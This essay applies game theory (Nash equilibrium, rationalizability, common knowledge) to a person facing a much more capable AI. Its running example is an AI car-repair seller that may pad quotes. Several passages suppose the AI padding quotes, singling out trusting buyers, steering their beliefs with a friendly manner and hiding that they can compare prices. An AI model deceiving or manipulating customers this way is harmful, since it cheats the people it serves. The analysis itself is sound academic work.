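# Is Nash equilibrium the right solution concept when players differ greatly in sophistication?

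## Games, equilibrium and what it means to be more sophisticated

Game theory is the study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Two shops setting prices are playing a game, and so are a driver and a parking inspector. To say how a game will go, a theorist needs a solution concept, a rule that assigns to each game the strategies or outcomes it predicts or recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes predicting from recommending. A concept can be good advice for players who all follow it but a poor forecast of what people do.

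The usual solution concept is Nash equilibrium, which John Nash set out in 1950 and 1951. It is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the players are. This causes little trouble when the players are much alike, but it may cause more when one is a highly capable AI system and the other is a person with limited information, memory and patience.

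### The quote game

Suppose an AI system that sells car repairs gives a quote to a human buyer who needs a repair. The quote is either Fair or Padded, and the buyer cannot tell which by reading it. She can Accept it or first Compare prices at other garages. A game consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. In each cell below, the buyer's payoff comes first.

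| | AI quotes Fair | AI quotes Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer Accepts | 10, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Buyer Compares | 8, 0 | 8, −1 |

A repair at the fair price is worth 10 to the buyer. If she accepts a padded quote, 4 of that goes to the AI. If she compares, she always gets a fair price but loses 2 in time and trouble, so she ends up with 8 whether or not the AI pads. A payoff of zero means the AI earns its normal margin, and it loses 1 if the buyer catches it padding. The AI moves first, but the two choices count as simultaneous because the buyer makes hers without knowing whether the quote is padded.

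In games of this kind, one party is tempted to break a rule and the other has to decide whether checking is worth the cost. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to the arms control problems of the 1960s and describes their later use in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

The buyer's best choice depends on her conjecture, her probabilistic belief about what the AI will do. If she puts the chance of a Fair quote at p, accepting is worth 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, while comparing is worth a sure 8. Her best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given her conjecture, is to Accept when p is above one half and to Compare when it is below. A player is rational if she chooses a best response to her own conjecture, whether or not the conjecture is correct. In this narrow sense, a buyer who trusts a crooked seller can be rational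 and still lose 4 on every repair.

### Two meanings of dominance

A strategy is dominant if it does better than every alternative whatever the others do, and dominated if some alternative does better whatever the others do. Theorists often add "strictly" to distinguish this from weak dominance. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and does better in at least one case. A rational player never chooses a strictly dominated strategy, because no belief about what the others will do could make it a best response. A weakly dominated strategy can still be a best response for a player who is certain that the cases where it does worse will not arise.

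Neither player in the quote game has a dominant strategy. The AI does better by padding if the buyer accepts and worse if she compares, and her best choice likewise depends on the AI's. Small changes to the payoffs would alter this. If the AI got 0 instead of −1 when caught, Padded would match Fair against a comparing buyer and beat it against an accepting one, so Fair would be weakly dominated. If comparing were so tedious that the buyer got only 5 from it, Accept would be dominant for her, since it gives her 10 when the quote is Fair and 6 when it is Padded.

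In ordinary speech, though, "dominance" means that one party comes out ahead of another. A clearer word for what matters here is "advantage", the extra payoff a player gets by being more sophisticated. A game can have a dominant strategy without giving the more sophisticated player any advantage, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. In the version used in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners get −1 each if both stay silent and −5 each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one gets 0 and the other gets −8. Confessing is dominant, so a brilliant prisoner and a dull one both confess and get −5 each.

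In the tedious version of the quote game, the buyer's dominant strategy is to accept, so the AI seller pads every time and earns its maximum of 4. That payoff comes from the seller's position in the game rather than the AI's sophistication, because even an unsophisticated seller would see that the buyer will accept. Position and sophistication can also reinforce each other. *Belief over reward in human and AI competition* describes experiments with human and machine players in which people who were better at forming beliefs about others' beliefs got better results, particularly in roles that already had more influence over the opponent.

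### The equilibrium, step by step

The buyer can also choose without forming a conjecture about the AI, by considering only what she can guarantee herself. A player's security level, or maximin value, is the highest expected payoff the player can guarantee whatever the other does. The buyer's is 8, because comparing gives her 8 whatever the AI does, while accepting with any positive probability risks a payoff of 6. The AI's security level is 0, which it can guarantee by always quoting Fair.

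In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the safe strategies are the same as the equilibrium strategies, a result that goes back to John von Neumann in 1928. The quote game is not zero-sum. Its payoffs add up to 10 when the buyer accepts and to 8 or 7 when she compares, so comparing uses up value the players could have shared.

None of the table's four cells is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would do better by switching. At Fair and Accept, the AI would rather pad and get 4 instead of 0. At Padded and Accept, the buyer would rather compare and get 8 instead of 6. At Padded and Compare, the AI would rather be fair and get 0 instead of −1. At Fair and Compare, the buyer would rather accept and get 10 instead of 8, which leads back to Fair and Accept.

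In a mixed strategy, a player chooses at random, with a set probability for each option. Matching pennies is a simple example of why players mix. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose, so each player should be unpredictable. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

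If the buyer compares with probability q, a Padded quote earns the AI 4(1 − q) − q = 4 − 5q, while a Fair quote earns 0.

- If q is below 0.8, padding pays more and the AI always pads. But a buyer who faces certain padding should always compare, so q cannot be below 0.8.
- If q is above 0.8, the AI is always fair. But then the buyer should never compare, so q cannot be above 0.8 either.
- That leaves q = 0.8, where the AI is indifferent. The buyer in turn will mix only if accepting and comparing pay her the same, and 6 + 4p = 8 gives p = 0.5.

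So there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer compares 80% of the time and the AI is fair 50% of the time. Her expected payoff is 8 and the AI's is 0.

Oddly, each player's probabilities in this calculation come from the other player's payoffs. Rasmusen (2005) finds this "a bit strange" in a game between a government that may give aid and a pauper who may look for work, where the pauper's 20% probability of working comes from differentiating the government's payoff. The same happens in the quote game. If comparing becomes easier, so that the buyer's payoff from it is 9, she still compares 80% of the time, but the AI is now fair 75% of the time. If the AI's profit on an accepted Padded quote rises from 4 to 9, the buyer compares 90% of the time and the AI still earns 0.

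This analysis applies even if nobody randomises. Theorists disagree about whether a mixed strategy describes real randomising or only the opponent's uncertainty. A crowd of buyers of whom four in five always compare would look the same to the AI as a single buyer who compares four times in five.

The traditional explanation for why players would reach a Nash equilibrium appeals to what they know about each other. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, this mutual knowledge becomes common knowledge.

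*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that if reasoning from common knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality singles out one outcome, that outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, since each player could foresee it and would still have to be content with her own choice. But even if a game has only one equilibrium, rational players may not play it unless each can replicate the other's deliberation or has watched the other play before. Between a person and a far more capable AI, probably at most one can replicate the other's deliberation. This is a reason to doubt that Nash equilibrium is the right solution concept for such players, though the exact conditions for equilibrium play are a separate question.

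### What makes one player more sophisticated

Herbert Simon, the economist who coined "bounded rationality", wanted a theory of choice that fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Information and computing capacity are two separate parts of sophistication, and in games there are at least six. A player can be strong in one part and weak in another, so calling someone "the stronger player" means little without specifying which part.

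Depth of reasoning about others is the number of steps in a thought such as "she expects me to expect her to accept". Level-k models vary this depth and assume that each player best responds to an opponent who reasons one step less deeply. The usual worry is that deeper reasoners will exploit shallower ones. This worry partly motivates *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests four language models to a depth of ten steps. But more depth is not always better. In *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues had more than 200 people and several language models divide 100 campaign trips among nine states, with each state going to whoever sent more. Strategies that reflected the right depth of reasoning did well, while shallower and deeper ones had no clear edge over primitive play. The people also beat the late-2025 language models.

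A player can reason ten steps from a wrong starting point, so deep reasoning does not guarantee accurate beliefs. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, designed experiments to separate the limit on a subject's own reasoning from her beliefs about her opponent, and found that both affected play. In some treatments the limit was binding for a large fraction of subjects, and a significant fraction also considered the opponent's incentive to think. According to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), AI reasoning models of that year could solve for the equilibrium of analytically clear games but struggled when they had to infer what another player had in mind. Unlike Nash equilibrium, rationalizability does not require players' conjectures to be correct, and self-confirming equilibrium allows false conjectures that experience never corrects.

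Accurate beliefs may not be best for the people who hold them. *Beliefs, credence goods and information campaigns* (Colombo and Ursino, 2020) models a market similar to the quote game, with honest and dishonest experts and consumers who can seek a second opinion. Consumers generally do best when their shared belief about the proportion of honest experts differs from the true proportion, presumably because how much consumers check affects how experts behave.

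A buyer may have the right conjecture, work out the right answer and then click the wrong button. A player's precision is how reliably she picks the better option. Quantal response models represent precision by a number, λ, which is zero for random choice and infinite for exact best response.

Players also differ in memory and computing power. The statistician Leonard Savage observed that the standard theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Finding an equilibrium also takes computation. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, note that there is no known polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time stays manageable as the game grows) for finding mixed equilibria, even with two players. A maximin strategy is easy to compute and requires knowing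 only one's own payoffs.

A puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein shows most clearly how forgetting hurts players in models of limited memory. A driver has to take the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads somewhere disastrous, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. At any exit, he cannot remember whether he has already passed one, so he cannot follow the plan "take the second exit". Unless he randomises, the best he can do is drive past both exits and get 1.

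A player who can predict an opponent wins at matching pennies. A player can also win some games by committing, which means fixing a course of action and having the other player believe it. Commitment can favour the less reasonable player, because having fewer options can be an advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If everyone knows that one driver is mad enough to go straight whatever happens, a sensible opponent swerves and loses.

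Finally, players can differ in their awareness of the available actions. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, mention companies that count on consumers not knowing they can lodge a complaint. In their opening example, player A can stop, for a payoff of 1, or pass the move to player B, who has two replies. In one Nash equilibrium, A passes because A expects B to choose the reply that is better for A. But if A is unaware of that reply, A expects the other one, which pays A 0, and so stops. Halpern and Rêgo conclude that Nash equilibrium seems to be the wrong concept here. A buyer who doesn't know she can compare prices is in a similar position, and the AI can inflate the prices it quotes her every time.

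The alternatives to Nash equilibrium each vary one or two of these parts and hold the others fixed. A theorem about players who differ in depth of reasoning is therefore not evidence about players who differ in memory. Similarly, an AI that reasons better than people may still misjudge them.

### Why the AI earns nothing

The derivation uses only the payoffs, not the AI's abilities, so an AI with a detailed model of human psychology earns 0, as does one that tosses a coin. This could be a fact about the world or about the concept of Nash equilibrium.

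The rules of the game partly limit what the AI can gain, however capable it is. A buyer who compares at least four times in five holds the AI's payoff to zero or less, and a buyer who always compares is guaranteed 8. She doesn't need to know how the AI reasons to do this. To earn more than zero against such a buyer, the AI would have to change the game, for instance by making comparison slower or by keeping her from learning that she can compare.

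But she does have to compare that often. Suppose she compares only 70% of the time. An AI that detects this habit pads every quote and gets 0.5 on average, leaving her with 7.4, while an AI that keeps to the equilibrium mixture gets 0.25. The difference is a small advantage in the strict sense. Nash equilibrium rules this out by assuming that she compares exactly 80% of the time, but it gives her no positive reason to do so, because against an AI that is fair half the time, she gets 8 on average whether she accepts or compares.

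The equilibrium payoffs, 8 and 0, equal the players' security levels, so each player could have guaranteed the same payoff by playing safe. John Harsanyi called games like this "unprofitable". Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote Robert Aumann as saying of such games that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". The buyer's 80% mixture is also riskier than always comparing, because it gives her only 7.6 if the AI pads every time. But playing safe is not stable either, because a buyer who sees that the AI always quotes Fair will stop comparing.

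People in the laboratory settle on neither equilibrium nor maximin play. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested two such games and found that neither accounted for more than 53% of choices. *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* reports an experiment with two options per player, as in the quote game. Subjects chose their probabilities explicitly, and their play was again far from both equilibrium and maximin play. Reading the 80% and the 50% as forecasts would therefore be rash.

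Some direct evidence that sophistication gives an advantage comes from outside the laboratory. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel run, kept secret from the participants, some were represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, and others by the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Those with the stronger model got objectively better deals, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* adds that those with the weaker one did not notice. This bargaining differed from the quote game, and AI agents did it on both sides, so the result does not refute the finding of zero advantage there. But it makes it hard to believe that sophistication gives no advantage in general. The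 zero in the quote game most likely comes from the assumption that each player's conjecture about the other is already correct. That assumption leaves open how a person facing a far more capable system would form a correct conjecture.

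## What Nash equilibrium assumes about the players, and what fails

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions under which two players will play a Nash equilibrium, and none of them is common knowledge. For decades game theorists had said, loosely, that players must have common knowledge of the game, of everyone's rationality or of the equilibrium itself. Aumann wrote in 1987 that common knowledge "underlies all of game theory". The paper lists more than a dozen works that say common knowledge is needed, some of them by Aumann or Brandenburger.

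### The theorem for two players

"Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that if every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows which strategies the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each choice is a best response to the others' choices. The players don't need to know anything about each other's knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a player correctly foresees the other's choice while believing there is a 50% chance that the other is irrational, and the two still end up in equilibrium.

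This helps little with the quote game, whose only equilibrium is mixed. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore side with the theorists who interpret a player's mixed strategy as the opponent's uncertainty about what the player will do. On this reading, the "50% Fair" in the equilibrium is the buyer's conjecture about the AI, and the "80% Compare" is the AI's conjecture about the buyer.

The theorem is that if two players' payoffs, their rationality, and their conjectures about each other are all mutual knowledge, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. To "know" something here means to give it probability 1.

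The proof starts with the AI, which knows that the buyer is rational and knows her payoffs and her conjecture about its action. It therefore gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses to her actual conjecture. By the same argument, the buyer gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses to the AI's conjecture. The two conjectures, treated as mixed strategies, are then a Nash equilibrium by definition, because each contains only best responses to the other.

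For example, suppose the buyer is 90% sure of a Fair quote and the AI knows it. The AI is then certain that she will accept, so it pads the quote. If she knows that the AI is certain of this, she must be certain that it will pad, which contradicts her 90%. Every pair of conjectures leads to a similar contradiction except the one in which the buyer gives Fair a 50% chance and the AI gives Compare an 80% chance. The theorem implies only that these beliefs are in equilibrium, so the AI may still pad and the buyer may still accept, leaving her with 6.

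The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. Aumann and Brandenburger also show that weaker conditions don't guarantee equilibrium. To guarantee it, the players must be rational, know that each other is rational, and know each other's payoffs as well as their own.

### Common knowledge of rationality

Many people still believe that common knowledge of rationality leads to Nash equilibrium. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a typical summary, in which rational players with a common prior can deduce an equilibrium and play it if all this is common knowledge. (Players have a common prior if all the differences between their probabilities come from differences in their information.)

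But common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for Nash equilibrium. It isn't necessary because the two-player theorem requires only that each player know the other is rational. To see why it isn't sufficient, suppose the AI pads because it expects the buyer to accept, and she accepts because she expects a Fair quote. She expects a Fair quote because she thinks the AI expects her to compare. She thinks it expects that because she thinks it believes she expects a Padded quote, and so on. Both players are rational and neither doubts the other's rationality at any level, but the buyer's expectation is wrong. Common knowledge of rationality narrows play only to the rationalizable strategies, and every strategy in the quote game is rationalizable. Adding a common prior still doesn't produce Nash equilibrium. Aumann showed in 1987 that it produces correlated equilibrium,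 a wider concept in which linked private signals can guide the players' choices.

For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger's second theorem does assume common knowledge, but only of the players' conjectures. It also assumes a common prior and mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality. Under these assumptions, each player's opponents all hold the same conjecture about that player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

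One of their examples shows why weaker assumptions are not enough. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt bets on the result. One bet pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise, and another pays him 2 whatever happens. Everyone thinks that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails. But Matt's information leads him to think that the coins will match three times in four, so the first bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. In a Nash equilibrium the two coins would be independent, so the first bet would be worth 1.5 and he should take the sure 2. All three players know one another's conjectures, and their rationality is common knowledge, yet the conjectures are not an equilibrium. The quote game becomes this harder, three-player case if the buyer brings an AI adviser that has interests of its own.

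### Which conditions fail, and on which side

The theorem assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. A seller with records of thousands of customers can estimate how much they mind spending an afternoon ringing round garages, so the AI may come close. But only the system's operator is likely to know what it earns on a padded quote or loses when a customer catches it, and the buyer may not know whether it aims to profit from this repair or to keep her as a customer next year. Yet those payoffs determine her equilibrium probability of comparing quotes.

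The rationality condition fails mainly because of the human buyer. The buyer can reasonably assume that a capable AI will pursue its payoff competently, even if probability 1 is too high. But the AI has good evidence that people misread quotes, lose patience and click the wrong button, so it can't give probability 1 to the buyer being rational. The more it learns about human buyers, the further its beliefs move from the theorem's conditions.

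The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the players know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger concede that it sounds odd to know what someone else thinks, and give the example of a woman buying a car. She knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and what those statistics are, so she knows his conjecture about her. They add that they "don't want to make too much of it". The example works because the salesman's beliefs come from statistics she can look up. If the seller is instead an AI that forms its estimate from her messages during the conversation, she has nothing to look up. The AI may still infer her conjecture from what she writes, or ask her whether she trusts the quote.

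Suppose the AI knows the buyer's payoffs, rationality and conjecture, while she knows none of these things about the AI. Half of the proof still holds because it uses only the AI's knowledge, so any action the AI thinks she might take is a best response to her conjecture. The other half fails because it requires her to know the same things about the AI. Her conjecture can therefore be anything, and the result depends on whether the probability in it is above or below 50%.

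| Buyer's belief that the quote is Fair | Buyer | AI | Buyer's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Accepts | Pads | 6 | 4 |
| Below 50% | Compares | Quotes Fair | 8 | 0 |

Either way, her conjecture is mistaken. The trusting buyer gets a padded quote, and the suspicious buyer spends 2 on checking a fair one. The AI knows both buyers' conjectures perfectly, but this gains it nothing against the suspicious one. It would gain more by changing her conjecture, perhaps through a friendly manner, than by knowing it in more detail.

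Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, argues that a contradiction arises in general if players do not know each other's particular conjectures and know only that everyone's beliefs will turn out to be correct. For example, two people want to meet but prefer different places. Each reasons that the other will correctly foresee where she goes and will follow, so each goes to her own favourite place, and at least one belief is false. The contradiction does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where the same reasoning leads both players to their maximin strategies. Ismail's argument needs a special notion of rationality, in which a player treats the other's correct belief as following from her own choice. Aumann and Brandenburger's players take the other's conjecture as given, so the two results do not conflict. But Ismail's result makes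 it harder to explain where mutually correct beliefs would come from.

### Expecting to lose without knowing how

A person may be better able to predict how an encounter with a capable AI will end than what the AI will do along the way. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor rejected a story about a superhuman mind, saying nobody could write it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making them yourself. Its programmers couldn't predict each move, but they had good reason to expect it to win.

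Suppose a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in each position. Your conjecture about the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that surprises you, its search has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

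This difference cannot arise in Aumann and Brandenburger's framework, because a player's conjecture and her payoffs together determine what she expects to get. The framework assumes that she can work out everything her beliefs imply. A human chess player can't, so she may expect to lose without being able to derive that from her probabilities for the moves. She can use that expectation to decide not to play for money, which she could not do from the move probabilities alone.

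Arbital notes that the idea may break down in a very simple, closed domain, where a person can already know the best play. The quote game is such a domain, because each side has only two moves and the AI, however clever it is, cannot take the buyer below 8 if she compares. The idea fits an open-ended negotiation better, where the AI chooses its words, its timing and which offers to make. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also says only that people cannot predict such a system's moves "without machine aid", so a buyer with a comparable AI of her own might recover some of the knowledge she lacks.

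### When almost common knowledge is not enough

Two parties may know a good deal about each other without meeting these conditions exactly. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that parties who nearly have common knowledge of the game may behave quite differently from parties who have it.

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) uses a version with two players who each decide whether to attack. In good conditions, each player gets 0.4 if both attack, a lone attacker gets −0.6, and a player who doesn't attack gets 0. If it is common knowledge that conditions are good, there is an equilibrium in which both attack and another in which neither does. In bad conditions, an attacker's payoff is negative whatever the other player does. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and only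 the first player sees which. If they are good, her computer sends a message to the second player's computer, which sends back a confirmation. The computers keep confirming each other's confirmations until a message is lost, and each message has a one-half chance of being lost.

Suppose the second player has received no message. Either conditions are bad, which had a probability of one half, or they are good and the first message was lost, which had a probability of one quarter. He therefore puts the chance of bad conditions at two thirds and does not attack. Now suppose the first player has sent a message and received no reply. She knows that conditions are good, but there is a two-thirds chance that her message was lost rather than his reply, in which case he will not attack. Her expected payoff from attacking is at most ⅓ × 0.4 − ⅔ × 0.6, or about −0.27, so she does not attack either.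 The same reasoning applies in turn to a player who has received one message, then two, and so on. Neither player attacks even after a hundred messages, when both know that conditions are good, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels.

The result reverses if we make one small change and replace the bad conditions with excellent ones, in which attacking is the better choice whatever the other player does. The same chain of reasoning then leads every player to attack. Someone who could observe only the first hundred levels of the players' beliefs could not tell the two situations apart.

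The standard definition of "almost" common knowledge is common p-belief, which Monderer and Samet (1989) introduced in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. Something is common p-belief if both players give it a probability of at least p, both give a probability of at least p to both doing so, and so on without end. In the e-mail game the players never have common p-belief that conditions are good for any p above one third, because each always thinks it twice as likely that her own last message was lost as that the other received it. But if they had common 0.9-belief, attacking together would again be an equilibrium. Each would give a probability of at least 0.8 to conditions being good and the other attacking too. Attacking would then be worth at least 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.04, even if the remaining 0.2 all fell on the worst outcome, a loss of 1.4 from attacking alone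 in bad conditions.

Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, compares common p-belief with a chain of separate beliefs, in which Ann is 90% sure of something, 90% sure that Bob is 90% sure of it, and so on. Players can almost always have such a chain and yet never have common p-belief for any p above one half, because someone who is 90% sure of each of two things need not be 90% sure of both. So a long record of each side's estimates of the other's estimates may not establish the common p-belief that equilibrium needs. A public event works better, such as a price list on a screen that each party can see the other looking at.

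Weinstein and Yildiz turned the e-mail game into a general theorem, which the quote game can illustrate. Suppose one buyer knows all the payoffs in the table but thinks the AI mistakes her for someone who enjoys comparing prices and always does it. Such an AI would quote Fair, so her only rational choice is to accept. A second buyer also knows the payoffs but thinks the AI takes her for someone who can't be bothered to compare. That AI would pad, so she must compare. The two buyers differ only in what they think the AI believes. The misunderstanding can also occur at the hundredth level of beliefs about beliefs, with every lower level matching the table, and still determine what the buyer does.

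Weinstein and Yildiz study games in which each action would be dominant under some payoffs that the players cannot rule out. They prove that any rationalizable action in such a game is the only rationalizable one under some beliefs arbitrarily close to the players' original beliefs. A prediction can therefore withstand small errors about the players' beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, so Nash equilibrium adds no robust predictions to those of rationalizability. In the quote game, every action is rationalizable, so no prediction about what either player will do is robust in this sense, including the 80% and the 50%.

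There are two good reasons not to treat the theorem as conclusive. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that it in effect gives up all common knowledge of payoffs, which is too demanding a test in many settings. If everyone knows that no garage can profit from undercharging, for example, there is no point in checking what would happen if one could. The theorem also counts beliefs as "close" if they agree at the lower levels, even if the situation as a whole was unlikely from the start. Weinstein and Yildiz defend this for players whose information did not come from a shared starting point. That seems a fair description of a person meeting an unfamiliar AI, but less so of two firms that have traded for years.

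The equilibrium prediction for the e-mail game also matches people's behavior poorly. Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) shows that when players reason to a limited depth, predictions no longer depend on remote levels of belief. Kets finds that such players can reach common belief more easily than the usual definition suggests, because a public event can create it without anyone thinking through every level. The paradox is mostly a problem for theorists who assume unlimited depth, but it would also affect an AI that reasons deeply and wrongly assumes that people do too.

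### Learning instead of knowing

All of this assumes that players reach equilibrium by thinking about each other. In his 1950 thesis, Nash also gave a "mass-action" interpretation, which *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes. Players for each position in the game are drawn from a large population and matched at random. They don't have to know the whole game or reason about it. They only have to "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies". If the frequency of each strategy is stable and nobody can do better by switching, the frequencies form a Nash equilibrium.

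Whether the frequencies become stable depends on the game. In the standard model, the replicator dynamics, strategies that earn more than the average become more common and those that earn less become rarer. The essay applies this model to the game of Hawk and Dove, in which two Hawks get −1 each, two Doves get 1 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 while the Dove gets 0. A single population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, as in the mixed equilibrium. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors, the population cycles without settling. In the quote game, where one side always has a reason to switch, the populations of buyers and sellers circle the equilibrium forever under the replicator dynamics without getting closer to it, although their long-run averages are exactly 80% and 50%.

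An AI seller also weakens this defence because it need not treat buyers as random draws from a population. Suppose four buyers in five always compare, the fifth always accepts, and the AI can recognise accepters from how they write. It will then pad only their quotes. It earns 4 from each accepter, an average of 0.8 per buyer compared with 0 in equilibrium, and each accepter gets 6. The accepters could learn to compare, but most people seldom need a large repair, while the AI handles thousands of quotes a week. A buyer who accepts a padded quote may also never discover that it was padded, so learning can settle on a false belief.

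### Equilibrium from "inheritance"

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, defend Nash equilibrium without relying on learning or on either player knowing that the other is rational. They look for a rule that marks some of each player's actions as plausible, in the original game and in every smaller game formed by removing actions. They place two conditions on this rule.

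The rationality condition requires that a single belief about the opponent make all of a player's plausible actions best responses. Rationalizability is more lenient, since it lets a different belief justify each action. Inheritance requires that plausible actions stay plausible when the players discard implausible ones. For example, if rock and paper are the only plausible actions in some game, removing an implausible third action should not make rock implausible.

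For almost all two-player zero-sum games, exactly one rule meets both conditions. It counts as plausible the actions in the supports of the Nash equilibrium, meaning those that each player uses with positive probability. Suppose we discard only the column player's implausible actions. The row player's plausible actions remain plausible by inheritance, so by rationality they are all best responses to a single belief about the column player's remaining actions. The same argument with the players swapped gives a second belief. Each belief gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, which is the same structure that ended Aumann and Brandenburger's proof.

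The argument doesn't carry over to all games, because a game that isn't zero-sum may have several equilibria, or its smaller games may impose conflicting requirements. In a simple coordination game, where two players get 2 each for both choosing the first option, 1 each for both choosing the second and nothing for a mismatch, three different rules meet the conditions, one for each equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt also give a game with four rows and three columns for which no rule meets the conditions, even though it has only one equilibrium. Removing the fourth row leaves only the first column plausible, while removing the third row leaves only the second column plausible. By inheritance, both columns must then be plausible when both rows are removed, but in that game a mixture of the two does worse than the third column whatever the row player does. With three or more players, the difficulty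 is that beliefs about several opponents may be correlated or may disagree, as Matt's bet illustrated.

Brandl and Brandt's argument covers every game that has a single equilibrium and whose smaller games each have a single equilibrium. This includes the quote game, although it is not zero-sum. The result is correct but rules out nothing here, because both of the buyer's actions and both of the AI's are in the equilibrium supports, and the argument places no limits on their probabilities. It therefore doesn't rule out as implausible an AI that pads every quote because it has found a trusting buyer.

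The argument has more force in games where some actions go unused in equilibrium, but there it is less convincing for unequal players. Suppose that in matching pennies with a stake of 1, the player who wants the coins to differ has an extra option that wins 1.2 against tails and loses 2 against heads. In equilibrium both players show heads and tails equally often, and the extra option goes unused because it would lose 0.4 on average. On Brandl and Brandt's account, it is never plausible. But if an AI has this option and knows that its human opponent shows tails 95% of the time, the option earns it 1.04 per round on average, compared with 0.90 for showing heads. Brandl and Brandt don't assume mutual knowledge of rationality, but they do assume that both players understand plausibility to persist in the way inheritance requires. An AI with good data on a predictable opponent has no reason to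 share that understanding.

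## Rationalizability: keeping rationality, dropping correct beliefs

A person may be unable to form a correct conjecture about a highly capable AI, but she can still ask what a rational opponent might do and how she could rationally reply. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently built a solution concept on this idea.

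A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some conjecture that is consistent with common knowledge of everyone's rationality. The buyer's conjecture can give positive probability only to AI strategies that are best responses to some conjecture about her. Those conjectures can include only strategies of hers that are best responses to some conjecture about the AI, and so on without end. None of the conjectures has to match what the other player actually does.

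Bernheim argues that Nash equilibrium depends on psychological assumptions about what players expect, which don't follow from rationality alone. He borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two natives go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists go to the Empire State Building. But if a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habits, no place is obvious. A person and an AI may be in the same position, since what seems obvious to one may not seem obvious to the other.

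### Elimination, round by round

Theorists usually find the rationalizable strategies by removing the others in rounds. The quote game is too small to show this, so suppose the buyer can make no check, a quick check that costs her 1, or a full check that costs her 4. The AI can give a Fair, Padded or Extreme quote. A quick check exposes an Extreme quote and recovers half of the padding in a Padded one, while a full check always gets her the fair price. The buyer's payoff comes first.

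| | Fair | Padded | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10, 0 | 6, 4 | 2, 8 |
| Quick check | 9, 0 | 7, 2 | 9, −1 |
| Full check | 6, 0 | 6, −1 | 6, −1 |

Four rounds reduce this game to one outcome.

| Round | Removed | Reason | Assumption used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full check | A quick check pays the buyer more against every quote | The buyer is rational |
| 2 | Fair | Padded pays the AI more against no check and against a quick check | The AI is rational and knows that the buyer is |
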